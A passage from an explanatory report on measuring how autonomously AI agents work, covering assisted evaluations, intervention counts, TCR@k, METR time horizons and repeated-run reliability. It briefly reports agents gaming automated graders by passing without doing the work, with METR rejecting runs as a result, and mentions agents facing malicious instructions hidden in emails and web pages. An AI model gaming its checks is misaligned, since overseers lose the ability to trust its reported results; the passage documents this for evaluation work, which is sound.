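In Scenario 1, as one would expect, agents struggled with execution when an expert planned the work and with planning when they had to plan it themselves. Scenario 2 showed the reverse. An expert's list still leaves choices within each step, and the judges faulted the guided agents in Scenario 2 for relying on things they had not verified. The sales agent could likewise follow the instruction "convert West's total" but use last quarter's exchange rate.

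These verdicts help with diagnosis but can't show how much a plan helps. The comparison used the best run in each condition, covered only two scenarios and had no human check on the judges. The agents without a set plan also started with less information, so the effect of the plan can't be separated from the effect of the missing context. To isolate the plan in the sales test, the tester would give all three versions the same files, background notes and total budget, run each version several times, and vary only the list of steps.

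A plan that an expert gives the agent before the run doesn't raise the intervention count, which covers only help given while the agent is working. The plan is still guidance, and if a report of "zero interventions" omits who wrote the plan, readers would credit the agent with the expert's work.

### The standby-user test

Feng and colleagues designed a test for the question of how little help an agent can manage with. They call it an assisted evaluation. A user stands by while the agent works and assists when the agent requests it. The tester first sets a pass mark, T, such as 80% of the tasks, and then proceeds in rounds:

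- In the opening round the user gives no help. An agent that reaches T is at level 5, with the user as an observer.
- If it falls short, the user may now do what an approver does, such as accepting or rejecting a proposed action. If the agent still falls short, the user also acts as a consultant, and so on down the scale.
- The rounds stop when the agent reaches T. The tester reads the log of what the user did in that round and assigns the matching level.

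Suppose the tester uses the files from ten past quarters. Alone, the sales agent gets five reports right. With the analyst as approver, it gets six right because she stops it from emailing one report to the wrong list, but she can't catch currency errors because her approval screen doesn't show the currency. With the analyst as consultant, the agent asks her about West's currency and gets nine right. With T at 80%, the agent is at level 3. This level is based on how much help the agent needed in the test, while the earlier one described only the designer's intention.

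An agent that turns out to be at level 1 needs five full rounds, which is a lot of testing. Feng et al. suggest starting at the level the tester expects, then giving less help in the next round if the agent passes and more if it fails. Each round should also start from clean copies of the files, with no memory of the previous one, or the agent will gain from practice as well as from help.

They offer the procedure as a sketch and have not tested it. One likely problem is its assumption that more user involvement gives better results. When Wu and colleagues had the simulated user volunteer information at a fixed point in coding and research tasks, the agent solved 27 tasks that it had failed with an ordinary partner, but failed 13 that it had previously solved. Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to help that came too early or distracted the agent. An agent could therefore pass with an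 approver but do worse with a consultant, so a tester who starts in the middle of the scale may miss the pass with an approver.

The other problem is that an agent may not ask for help. On the research tasks in the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a proposal in 26 of 30 cases and passed in none. A partner was available throughout, but the agent mostly went ahead without consulting the user. If a test gives help only on request, such an agent looks incapable, even when a single remark from an observant person might have been enough. Rerunning a few of the failed tasks with a helper who may speak up unprompted would distinguish an agent that can't do the work from one that doesn't know it needs help.

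### Counting interventions

The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by the amount of work, measured in units such as tasks, hours or steps. Testers use different denominators, so they have to state which one they chose. Wu and colleagues use the human's share of all steps in a run. A high rate on that measure doesn't mean the help worked. On coding tasks, the simulated user took 41% of the steps with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that solved 1.7% of the tasks with or without a user. On research tasks, the user took 20% of the steps with GPT-4.1, and the share of tasks solved rose from 13% without a user to 67% with one.

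A rate also says nothing about which tasks absorbed the help. For that, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define the task completion rate at k, or TCR@k:

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k interventions ÷ all tasks attempted

Suppose the sales agent attempts ten tasks. It completes eight of them, with 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4 interventions, and fails the other two. The results are:

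| Interventions allowed per task | Tasks completed | TCR@k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| At most 1 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| At most 2 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| At most 3 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| 4 or more | 8 of 10 | 80% |

The overall completion rate is 80%, but the agent achieved only half of those successes by itself. The eight successes took eight interventions, a total that Kolluri and his co-authors call the human-in-the-loop load. Going from 40% to 60% took two interventions, and the next ten points took another two. The last ten points took four, all on one report, which the analyst may reasonably decide to do herself.

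The load leaves out failed tasks. Kolluri's group reasons that a person would notice the agent getting nowhere and stop it, so counting interventions on those runs would be unrealistic. That makes sense for their purpose, but an analyst who tried to save a failing report still spent time on it. If the two failures took three interventions each, she intervened 14 times, or 1.4 times per task. A tester who wants to know how much effort it takes to use the agent should report that figure too.

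Which of two agents ranks higher can depend on whether they are compared by tasks completed or by approvals needed. Kolluri and his colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, tested agents that must resist malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages. Their agent asks for approval only when the software can't establish that an action follows the security rules. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, it completed 73.2% of the tasks and needed about 19 approvals in total. An earlier secure agent completed 75.7% and needed about 37.

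No one actually approved actions in those tests; the researchers counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that the user would say yes. Their figures therefore measure how often the agent would interrupt a user, not whether the user would really check its actions. The number of interruptions also depends on how the designer structures approvals. In one of their examples, an email lists ten jobs. The user can approve ten actions one by one, or mark the email as trustworthy once and let the agent do all ten. The second option needs only one approval, but that approval carries as much responsibility as the ten separate ones.

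TCR@0 should not replace a test of the agent working alone, because an agent with a helper available may ask a question it could have answered itself, and that run then no longer counts towards TCR@0. TCR@1 has a similar limitation, since it is calculated from runs with plentiful help. An analyst who knew she had only one intervention might save it for the currency instead of using it on the file name.

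#### A real case, and the difference between a click and a rescue

*CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai and colleagues, 2026) reports completion and autonomy rates for an agent that writes and runs engineering simulations. The agent attempted 50 simple structural problems three times each. In the best version, a language model read the error messages after a failure and rewrote the script. That version completed 93% of its runs, and 84% of runs were logged as fully autonomous.

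The 84% may overstate TCR@0 because it is a share of all runs, including failed ones. Of the 150 runs, 139 were complete and 126 were autonomous. If all 11 failed runs were autonomous, only 115 runs (77%) were both complete and autonomous, so the true TCR@0 is between 77% and 84%. A run counted as complete if the software had produced at least one image of the results, but human raters separately scored the quality of the work and gave this version an average of 3.59 out of 4.

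Another version repaired failures with fixed rules. It completed 77% of its runs, but its autonomous share was zero. Lin and colleagues explain that somebody had to confirm each repair before the script ran again, and the system logged the confirmation as a loss of autonomy. A version that made no repairs completed 69% of its runs and also scored zero, even though it had no repairs to confirm. These zeros seem to reflect how the researchers classified the designs more than how much people did. A manager might conclude from them that engineers had to save every run, when the rule-based version required at most a click.

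Counting every intervention equally causes the same problem in the ten sales tasks. The report with four interventions may have needed only a click to open each of four folders, while one of the reports with a single intervention may have been wrong until the analyst noticed that euros had not been converted. TCR@1 still counts the second report as a success and the first as a failure.

Counting approvals, answers and corrections separately is usually enough to distinguish necessary help from convenient help. In a doubtful case, the tester can restore the run to the moment before the intervention and let the agent continue several times without it. The help was necessary if the agent usually fails, and only convenient if it usually finishes correctly. This test doesn't work for approvals, because an agent that has to wait for permission will always stop without it. For those, the tester should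 check whether the analyst changed or refused anything.

### Where guided results mislead

People often help the agent without logging it. The analyst may tidy the East folder before the test starts, restart a run that has begun badly, or leave last quarter's note about euros in the standing instructions. The note is a legitimate part of how the company uses the agent, but the agent might fail without it, so the report should include it with the other instructions. Feng and colleagues would accept either automatic logs or a diary kept by the user. Automatic logs are safer because people forget small acts of help. Someone other than the helper should prepare the files.

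A skilled helper can also make an agent look more capable than it is. Wu and colleagues gave their simulated user three different personalities in each field and kept the task, the agent and the user's information the same. The share of tasks solved differed between the best and worst personality by 22 percentage points in coding, 33 in research and 63 in bargaining, but by less than seven in customer service. The human share of the steps hardly changed, so an intervention rate would not have shown which personalities helped the agent most. One precaution is to use several helpers who resemble the agent's intended users. It also helps to time them doing the task alone. If an analyst can write a report in 30 minutes and spends 28 guiding the agent, a correct result is weak evidence in the agent's favour.

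Many benchmarks use simulated users because they are cheap and repeatable, but they behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, cooperated more and objected less when something went wrong.

Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. An agent's success rate also varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the user, so a small gap between two agents may come from the simulated user. Checks on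 simulators can also miss bias. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately made a simulated user favour one agent. This changed the agent's scores and rank, but none of the three evaluation suites tested detected the favouritism.

Some simulated users give more detailed feedback than most real users could. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi et al., 2026) uses a model to play the user on long tasks such as building a game. When the agent's work scores below 60%, the agent receives feedback on which marking criteria the work failed and why. Human experts rated this feedback 4.69 out of 5 for consistency with their own explanations. But few real users have a marking sheet, and an analyst who could list every error in the sales report would already have done most of the work of preparing it. Results after such feedback are a useful measure of how well an agent repairs faults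 that someone else has found, but they overstate what it would achieve with an ordinary user.

### What guided results are good for

If the company always intends to have an analyst work with the agent, it needs the guided result, provided the helper in the test resembles the analyst. Guided tests are also the best way to find the step where an agent fails. Errors carry forward, so the tester learns little about the later steps from an unaided run that goes wrong early. If a helper corrects the mistake, the tester can evaluate those steps fairly.

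A shared plan also makes it possible to compare different agents on the same steps. Lohrasbi and colleagues score each step by how many more tokens, attempts and minutes an agent needed than the other agents did. Only above-average use raises the score, and a high score can reveal a weak point even where the agent eventually succeeded. The method fails when agents write their own plans, because step four for one agent may be step nine for another. It also can't detect a step that all the agents find equally hard, because no agent's use is above average.

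Partial results can show an agent's ability before it can finish whole tasks. In the security puzzles, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 47% of the guiding questions but found only 10% of the secret strings with their help. A tester who saw only the second figure would have underestimated how much of the work the model could do. But some of the questions contained hints, so the 47% overstates what the model could do unaided.

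Suppose the guided sales runs show that the analyst corrected West's currency in seven quarters out of ten and little else. The developer can add a currency check to the scaffold, or keep the analyst at that one point and stop asking her about the other steps. Either change needs a new test. For the currency check, that means running the agent on new quarters without anyone correcting it.

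## Measuring what one agent does without help

An unaided test of the sales agent needs new quarters and nobody to catch the euros. Sending the analyst away is only part of the job, because help can also come from a hint in the instructions, a restart after a bad beginning or a kind grader who overlooks a small slip. A workable procedure closes each of these routes:

1. Write one instruction and give it to the agent unchanged in every run.
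2. Answer no questions, and tell the agent beforehand that nobody will.
3. Set a budget of time and tokens, and stop the run when the agent reaches it.
4. Have software grade the result, or a person who doesn't know whether an agent or a human produced it.
5. Give skilled people the same instruction, files and tools, and time them.

The rule about questions causes the most trouble. If South's file is missing a week, a sensible office worker would ask about it. With nobody to ask, a good agent might send the report with a note about the gap, or stop and explain why. Before the test, the tester has to decide how to score each of these. One reasonable choice is to accept the report with the note and count the stopped runs separately, since in those runs the finance team receives no report but also no wrong one. The tester should also remove any requirement to wait for permission before sending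 an email, and connect the agent to a test mailbox.

An agent's result can depend on its budget. An agent that runs out of tokens while comparing the two East files fails, but it might have finished with twice as many. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, limits both tokens and time, then checks whether the model had enough tokens, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also runs each task six times.

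METR chooses a scaffold for each model by trying it on a small set of practice tasks, then takes its measurements on a separate, larger set. The separation matters because a developer who adjusts the sales agent's scaffold after watching it fail on the test quarters has corrected the agent, just earlier than the analyst would have. Even a neutral change of software can affect the results. When METR (2026) moved to a new testing platform in January, it ran five models on the same tasks on both platforms, and GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old one.

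For the sales report, software can check the total, the number of emails sent and whether the regional files are unchanged. The written commentary needs a human grader, who should receive the agent's reports mixed with analysts' reports, with all names removed. Automatic grading also needs checking, because an agent may find a way to pass the test without doing the work. METR looks for such runs with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

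The human baseline measures how hard a task is. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. The geometric mean of three times is the cube root of their product, and one very slow person affects it less than the ordinary average. If three analysts new to the job need 20, 40 and 80 minutes for the sales report, the geometric mean is 40 minutes, while the ordinary average is about 47. Leaving out failed attempts can make hard tasks seem shorter than they are. If two analysts give up after three hours and the third finishes in one, the task counts as one hour's work.

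### From human times to a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tester records whether the agent succeeds at each task, fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time for that task, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

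The research group Epoch AI explains the fit in *METR Time Horizons*. It is a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, and it uses the logarithm of the human time. This means that the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from four hours to eight. The curve can take this form:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly 50%. For an invented agent with a horizon of four hours and k = 1, it gives:

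| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 89% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This agent's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope k. With the same 50% horizon, it would be 15 minutes if k were 0.5 and two hours if k were 2.

The slope is hard to estimate because the fitted curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks (METR, 2026). A few failures on those tasks make the slope shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The invented agent's 50% horizon could therefore be as short as 2.6 hours instead of four, and its 80% horizon as long as two hours instead of one.

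A company that emails figures to its finance team would probably want a success rate much higher than 80%. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could distort the result. The formula would put the invented agent's 99% horizon at about two and a half minutes, but an estimate that far along the curve depends mostly on the choice of formula.

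A four-hour time horizon does not mean that the agent works for four hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR. It also does not measure how long people leave agents alone in everyday use, which depends on trust as well as ability.

An agent's success rate on a particular task can also be far from 50%, even if the task is as long as the agent's 50% horizon. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the sales report were a task of that length, the agent might get it right nearly every quarter or never, and you couldn't tell which from the horizon.

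METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. By the same reasoning, preparing a sales report on 40 offices is not ten times as long a task as preparing one on four if the extra offices only add more files to total. The task becomes longer if each file changes how the analyst has to read the others.

### METR's figures

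METR's January 2026 estimates, with 95% confidence intervals, show how quickly the 50% horizon has grown and how uncertain it is:

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
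| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than METR's earlier estimate, mainly because METR had changed its tasks. The set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and METR removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The change also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Because a horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, comparing figures from different versions of the set can mislead.

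Later models soon outgrew the new set of tasks. Metavert reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours after correcting a statistical error that had produced a figure of about 14.5. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR published its latest update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon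 is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it is nearly three doublings above the January figure for Claude Opus 4.5.

### What the tasks leave out

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. In January METR had human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26. None of its tasks was longer than 30 hours. The top of the scale, which gets most of the attention, therefore had the least evidence.

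The tasks in that set come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are also tidier than most work, because each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, it found that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

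Other benchmarks have a similar bias. Wang and colleagues, in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched examples from 43 agent benchmarks to occupations in the United States. Most examples fell under computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. They estimate that management work is 88% digital and legal work 70%, but only 1.4% of the examples concerned management and 0.3% concerned legal work. They suggest that benchmark designers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and answers are easy to check. Software can check the total in the sales report, but not whether the commentary would help the finance director.

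METR's November update includes some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models that can finish a week of checkable work are evidently much weaker on tasks with no automatic check. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind many recent gains, is also harder to apply to such tasks, because it rewards a model for results that someone has to be able to score.

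The last complication is that METR times people who are new to the task, whom it compares to a new employee or a freelance contractor. An analyst who has prepared the sales report for years might need 30 minutes, while a skilled newcomer might need two hours because they have to find the folders and learn the offices' habits. The company should compare the agent's horizon with the newcomer's two hours to predict how well the agent will do, but use the analyst's 30 minutes to work out how much time the agent will save.

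### Complexity instead of human time

Wang and colleagues measure tasks by complexity rather than by how long people take, arguing that human time mixes the difficulty of a task with differences between people. The three analysts, for example, took 20, 40 and 80 minutes on the same report. Wang and colleagues put tasks from different benchmarks on one complexity scale, and define an agent's autonomy as the highest complexity at which its success rate stays above a chosen threshold.

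Suppose a tester ranks five versions of the sales report by complexity and runs the agent on each:

| Level | What the agent has to handle | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four tidy files in one currency | 98% |
| 2 | The same, with West in euros | 94% |
| 3 | The same, with a corrected East file | 83% |
| 4 | The same, with a week missing from South | 61% |
| 5 | The same, with offices that disagree about who made a sale | 35% |

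The agent's autonomy is level 3 at an 80% success threshold and level 4 at a 50% threshold. As with time horizons, the level means little without the success rate. The levels also give a clue about why the agent fails, because its success falls sharply when data are missing. A time horizon could hide this, since a missing week of data may add only five minutes to a person's work.

Ranking tasks by complexity requires somebody to decide what makes one task more complex than another. The order in the table seems reasonable to a person, but an agent might find a missing week easier than a corrected file. Human time at least comes from observation, and a manager can understand "two hours" without learning a scale. The levels are probably more useful for one company's report, but human time has worked better so far for comparing models over several years because METR can apply it to very different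 tasks.

### How long unaided work now gets

Some tests now leave agents to work for half a day or more. In July, ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, introduced *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 tasks, and released 51 of them publicly. The full set ranges from software engineering and scientific problems to games and formal proofs. The recorded expert effort averages 57.2 hours per task, with a maximum of 320. Nineteen of the tasks come from work in finance, education, healthcare and law, and each would take an experienced professional about three full days.

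Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each made three 12-hour runs on every task. The agent works in one sealed environment, and a separate one holds the hidden tests. The agent can submit work during a run and receives a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. The software also grades the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the result, so the researchers can follow its progress between submissions.

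The 57 hours describe the size of the tasks, not the amount of work that the agents finished. ByteDance chose tasks on which no current agent could reach the top score, so a plain completion rate would have been close to zero and told the researchers little. They tracked a score out of 100 instead. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

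Here t is the time the agent has worked, S_max is the score it would eventually approach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β is how abruptly progress comes. Suppose an agent has an S_max of 60 points, a t_mid of three hours and a β of 1. It scores 30 after three hours, 48 after 12 and about 53 after 24. Doubling the budget from 12 hours to 24 gains only five points, so a 12-hour test shows most of what this agent can do, while a three-hour test shows half.

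The curve fitted the averages very closely for all five models and also held in smaller sets of runs lasting 28 and 72 hours. Single tasks were much less regular, with long plateaus, sudden jumps and some setbacks. The curve is useful for choosing a budget for a whole benchmark, but it can't predict when the sales agent will finish one report.

No person helps the agents in *EdgeBench*, but the feedback makes the test easier than a single unaided attempt. On the professional tasks, the feedback imitates rounds of review by a client. If a hidden checker reported that the sales agent's total was wrong, the agent could look again and find the euros. That is roughly the help the analyst gave it in the guided test. In *EdgeBench*, an expert wrote the help beforehand and software delivered it, much like a plan that an expert supplies before a run. A tester who uses this design should report the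 score of the first submission as well as the final one, because the company's agent will normally get only one chance to email the finance team.

Results are less impressive when the standard is whether an employer would accept the work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. One organisation's tasks can't represent all professional work, but they are a useful check on the time horizons because they come from people's actual jobs.

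### Guided and unaided work at OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports on how its own researchers use agents, which give a rare comparison of guided and unaided work outside a benchmark. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared in September. Success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

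That means fewer than half of the successes were unaided, so counting every success would give more than twice the unaided rate. Some of the interventions may have been unnecessary, since a researcher watching an agent may step in before it can correct itself. OpenAI's data can't separate those cases from interventions the agent needed. The data are closer to TCR@0, the share of tasks completed with no interventions when help is available, than to a test of an agent working alone.

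In November, a second OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gave estimates of how often agents succeeded without intervention:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied more with the kind of work than with its length. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching them. They succeeded in 25% of tasks involving inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Between August and October, agents succeeded in 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

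These rates depend on how OpenAI judged success. In the September report, an AI agent classified each session's outcome using evidence in the session's records, and nobody graded the tasks against a criterion set in advance. OpenAI left out uncertain cases, which can affect the rate. If 100 tasks include 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 uncertain cases, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI also estimated the human times instead of measuring them. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human correction, and a classifier might miss some of these.

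The rise from March to October may also partly reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned of this, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes the same point. If researchers delegate equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, with success rates of 79% and 25%, the overall rate is 52%. If they then learn from experience and make three-quarters of the tasks monitoring, the rate rises to about 66% without any improvement in the agent. The bias can also run the other way. OpenAI found in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work over time, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was.

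A company can separate the two effects by testing each new version of the agent on the same set of old tasks. For the sales report, that means saving the files from ten past quarters. If the agent does better on those files, it has improved. If it does better only on current work, the analyst may have become better at choosing what to give it.

Companies also use different definitions. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic's figure is a share of all that work and allows guidance, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate for delegated tasks without intervention, so the two figures don't show which company is ahead.

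In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used the figures from OpenAI and similar ones from Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours. Extrapolating METR's trend to newer models with Epoch AI's capability index gave a horizon 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate.

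Naam's comparison is a useful warning against treating a benchmark horizon as a forecast of performance in office work, but part of the gap comes from how people measured the times. A specialist who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than the skilled newcomers whom METR times. If that were true of all OpenAI's tasks, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. Messier instructions and results that are harder to check could plausibly explain much of the rest. His title goes too far, because METR never presented its horizon as a measure of ordinary work.

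### What completion measures are good for

Completion measures are useful mainly because they let researchers compare agents. Wu and colleagues found that in guided tests, the simulated user's personality alone can change how many tasks the agent solves. An unaided test has no helper whose skill or patience can affect the score. If two agents receive the same instruction, files and budget and only one sends a correct report, the difference is due to the agents or to chance, and more runs can rule out chance.

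These measurements are also good for tracking progress. METR's horizons are uncertain, and its doubling time has changed with its tasks and methods, but it found exponential growth with both versions of its task set and in follow-up work on other fields. ByteDance used different tasks and a different measure, and found that the speed at which agents learn during a run doubled about every three months. OpenAI's success rates on real work roughly doubled or better in seven months. None of these results is precise, but a mistake in one method is unlikely to explain why all three show improvement.

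Finally, a completion rate helps to bound what is possible. If an agent prepares a correct report alone, on files it has never seen, the task is within reach of that model and scaffold. A failure is weaker evidence, because a better scaffold or a larger budget might have changed the result. A benchmark score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do on those tasks with better support. For ordinary work, which is messier, the same score is usually closer to an upper bound. If the sales agent completes the reports for three of ten past quarters with tidy files and a generous budget, the company has little reason to expect better when the offices send their files late.

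## Testing whether success repeats

Two agents with the same 60% completion rate can differ in how reliably they repeat a success. Suppose the analyst tries two agents on ten regular jobs, including the quarterly sales report. Agent A completes the same six jobs on every run and fails the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of completing any of the ten on any run. Over three runs, A succeeds every time on 60% of the jobs, but B does so on only about 22% on average, because 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.216.

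If the analyst knows she has agent A, she can give it the six jobs it can do and do the other four herself. She can't safely give B any of the jobs, because it fails each one four times in ten and she can't tell when. Running each job only once can't distinguish the two agents, however many jobs she tries.

Some real agents differ in much the same way. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Software then checked whether the right records had changed and the others had not. Two of the models had almost the same average:

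| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average completion rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks completed on all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks completed on some runs | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks never completed | 147 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra is much closer to Agent A, and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, is closer to Agent B.

### Success at least once and success every time

Two measures separate these cases. Let p be an agent's chance of completing a task on one run, and k the number of runs. If the runs are independent:

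success at least once in k runs (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

success on all k runs (pass^k) = p^k

For an agent with p = 90%, the measures move apart quickly as k grows:

| Runs (k) | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 8 | 99.999999% | 43% |

An agent that gets nine out of ten quarterly reports right has less than a 50% chance of getting all eight reports right over two years.

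Success at least once is the right measure for someone who can compare several attempts and pick a good one, while success every time matters more to someone who uses whatever the agent produces. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, gave models 100 difficult programming tasks and ran each model five times. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar average scores. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five runs on 15 tasks, against nine for Claude Opus 5.5. A programmer with good tests for choosing between attempts should prefer Claude Opus 5.5. One who can run the agent only once should probably prefer GPT-6 Astra, though the numbers are small.

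The tester has to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If the sales agent succeeds on eight runs out of ten, the obvious estimate for three successes in a row is 0.8³, or 51%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this estimate is too high on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of three runs that contain only successes, which here is 56 out of 120, or 47%. The tester should also do the calculation for each task before averaging. Cubing the overall rate of 60% would give 22% for both A and B and hide the difference that the repeated runs were meant to show.

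### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeated success is only part of what makes an agent reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) looked at how safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge their systems, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into 12 measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

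Consistency means behaving the same way on repeated runs under the same conditions. Each task's outcome score is (2p − 1)², where p is now the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. Agent A scores 1 on every job, and B would score 0.04 with enough runs. The Princeton team used only five runs per task, and with so few, chance would raise B's average score to about 0.23, making it look more consistent than it is. Other measures compare the kinds of action the agent takes, their order, and the time and money it uses.

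The outcome score counts failing every time as consistent, so A gets full marks even for the four jobs it can't do. The score therefore means little without the completion rate, which the Princeton team calls accuracy.

Robustness is how well an agent copes with changed conditions. The tester runs the tasks again with a change, then divides the new completion rate by the old one and caps the result at 1. The Princeton team made tools fail 20% of the time, altered details such as field names and date formats, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. If the sales agent succeeds on 80% of runs when told to "prepare the quarterly report" and 72% when told to "pull together the Q3 numbers", its robustness to wording is 0.9.

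Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. After each run, the agent rates how confident it is. Calibration compares those ratings with the results, so that jobs rated 80% should succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination asks whether successes get higher ratings than failures. The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

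The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If A reports 100% confidence on the six jobs it succeeds at and 0% on the others, it scores a perfect 1. B's best possible score is 0.76, which it gets by reporting 60% every time. B is then perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help an analyst decide which report to check.

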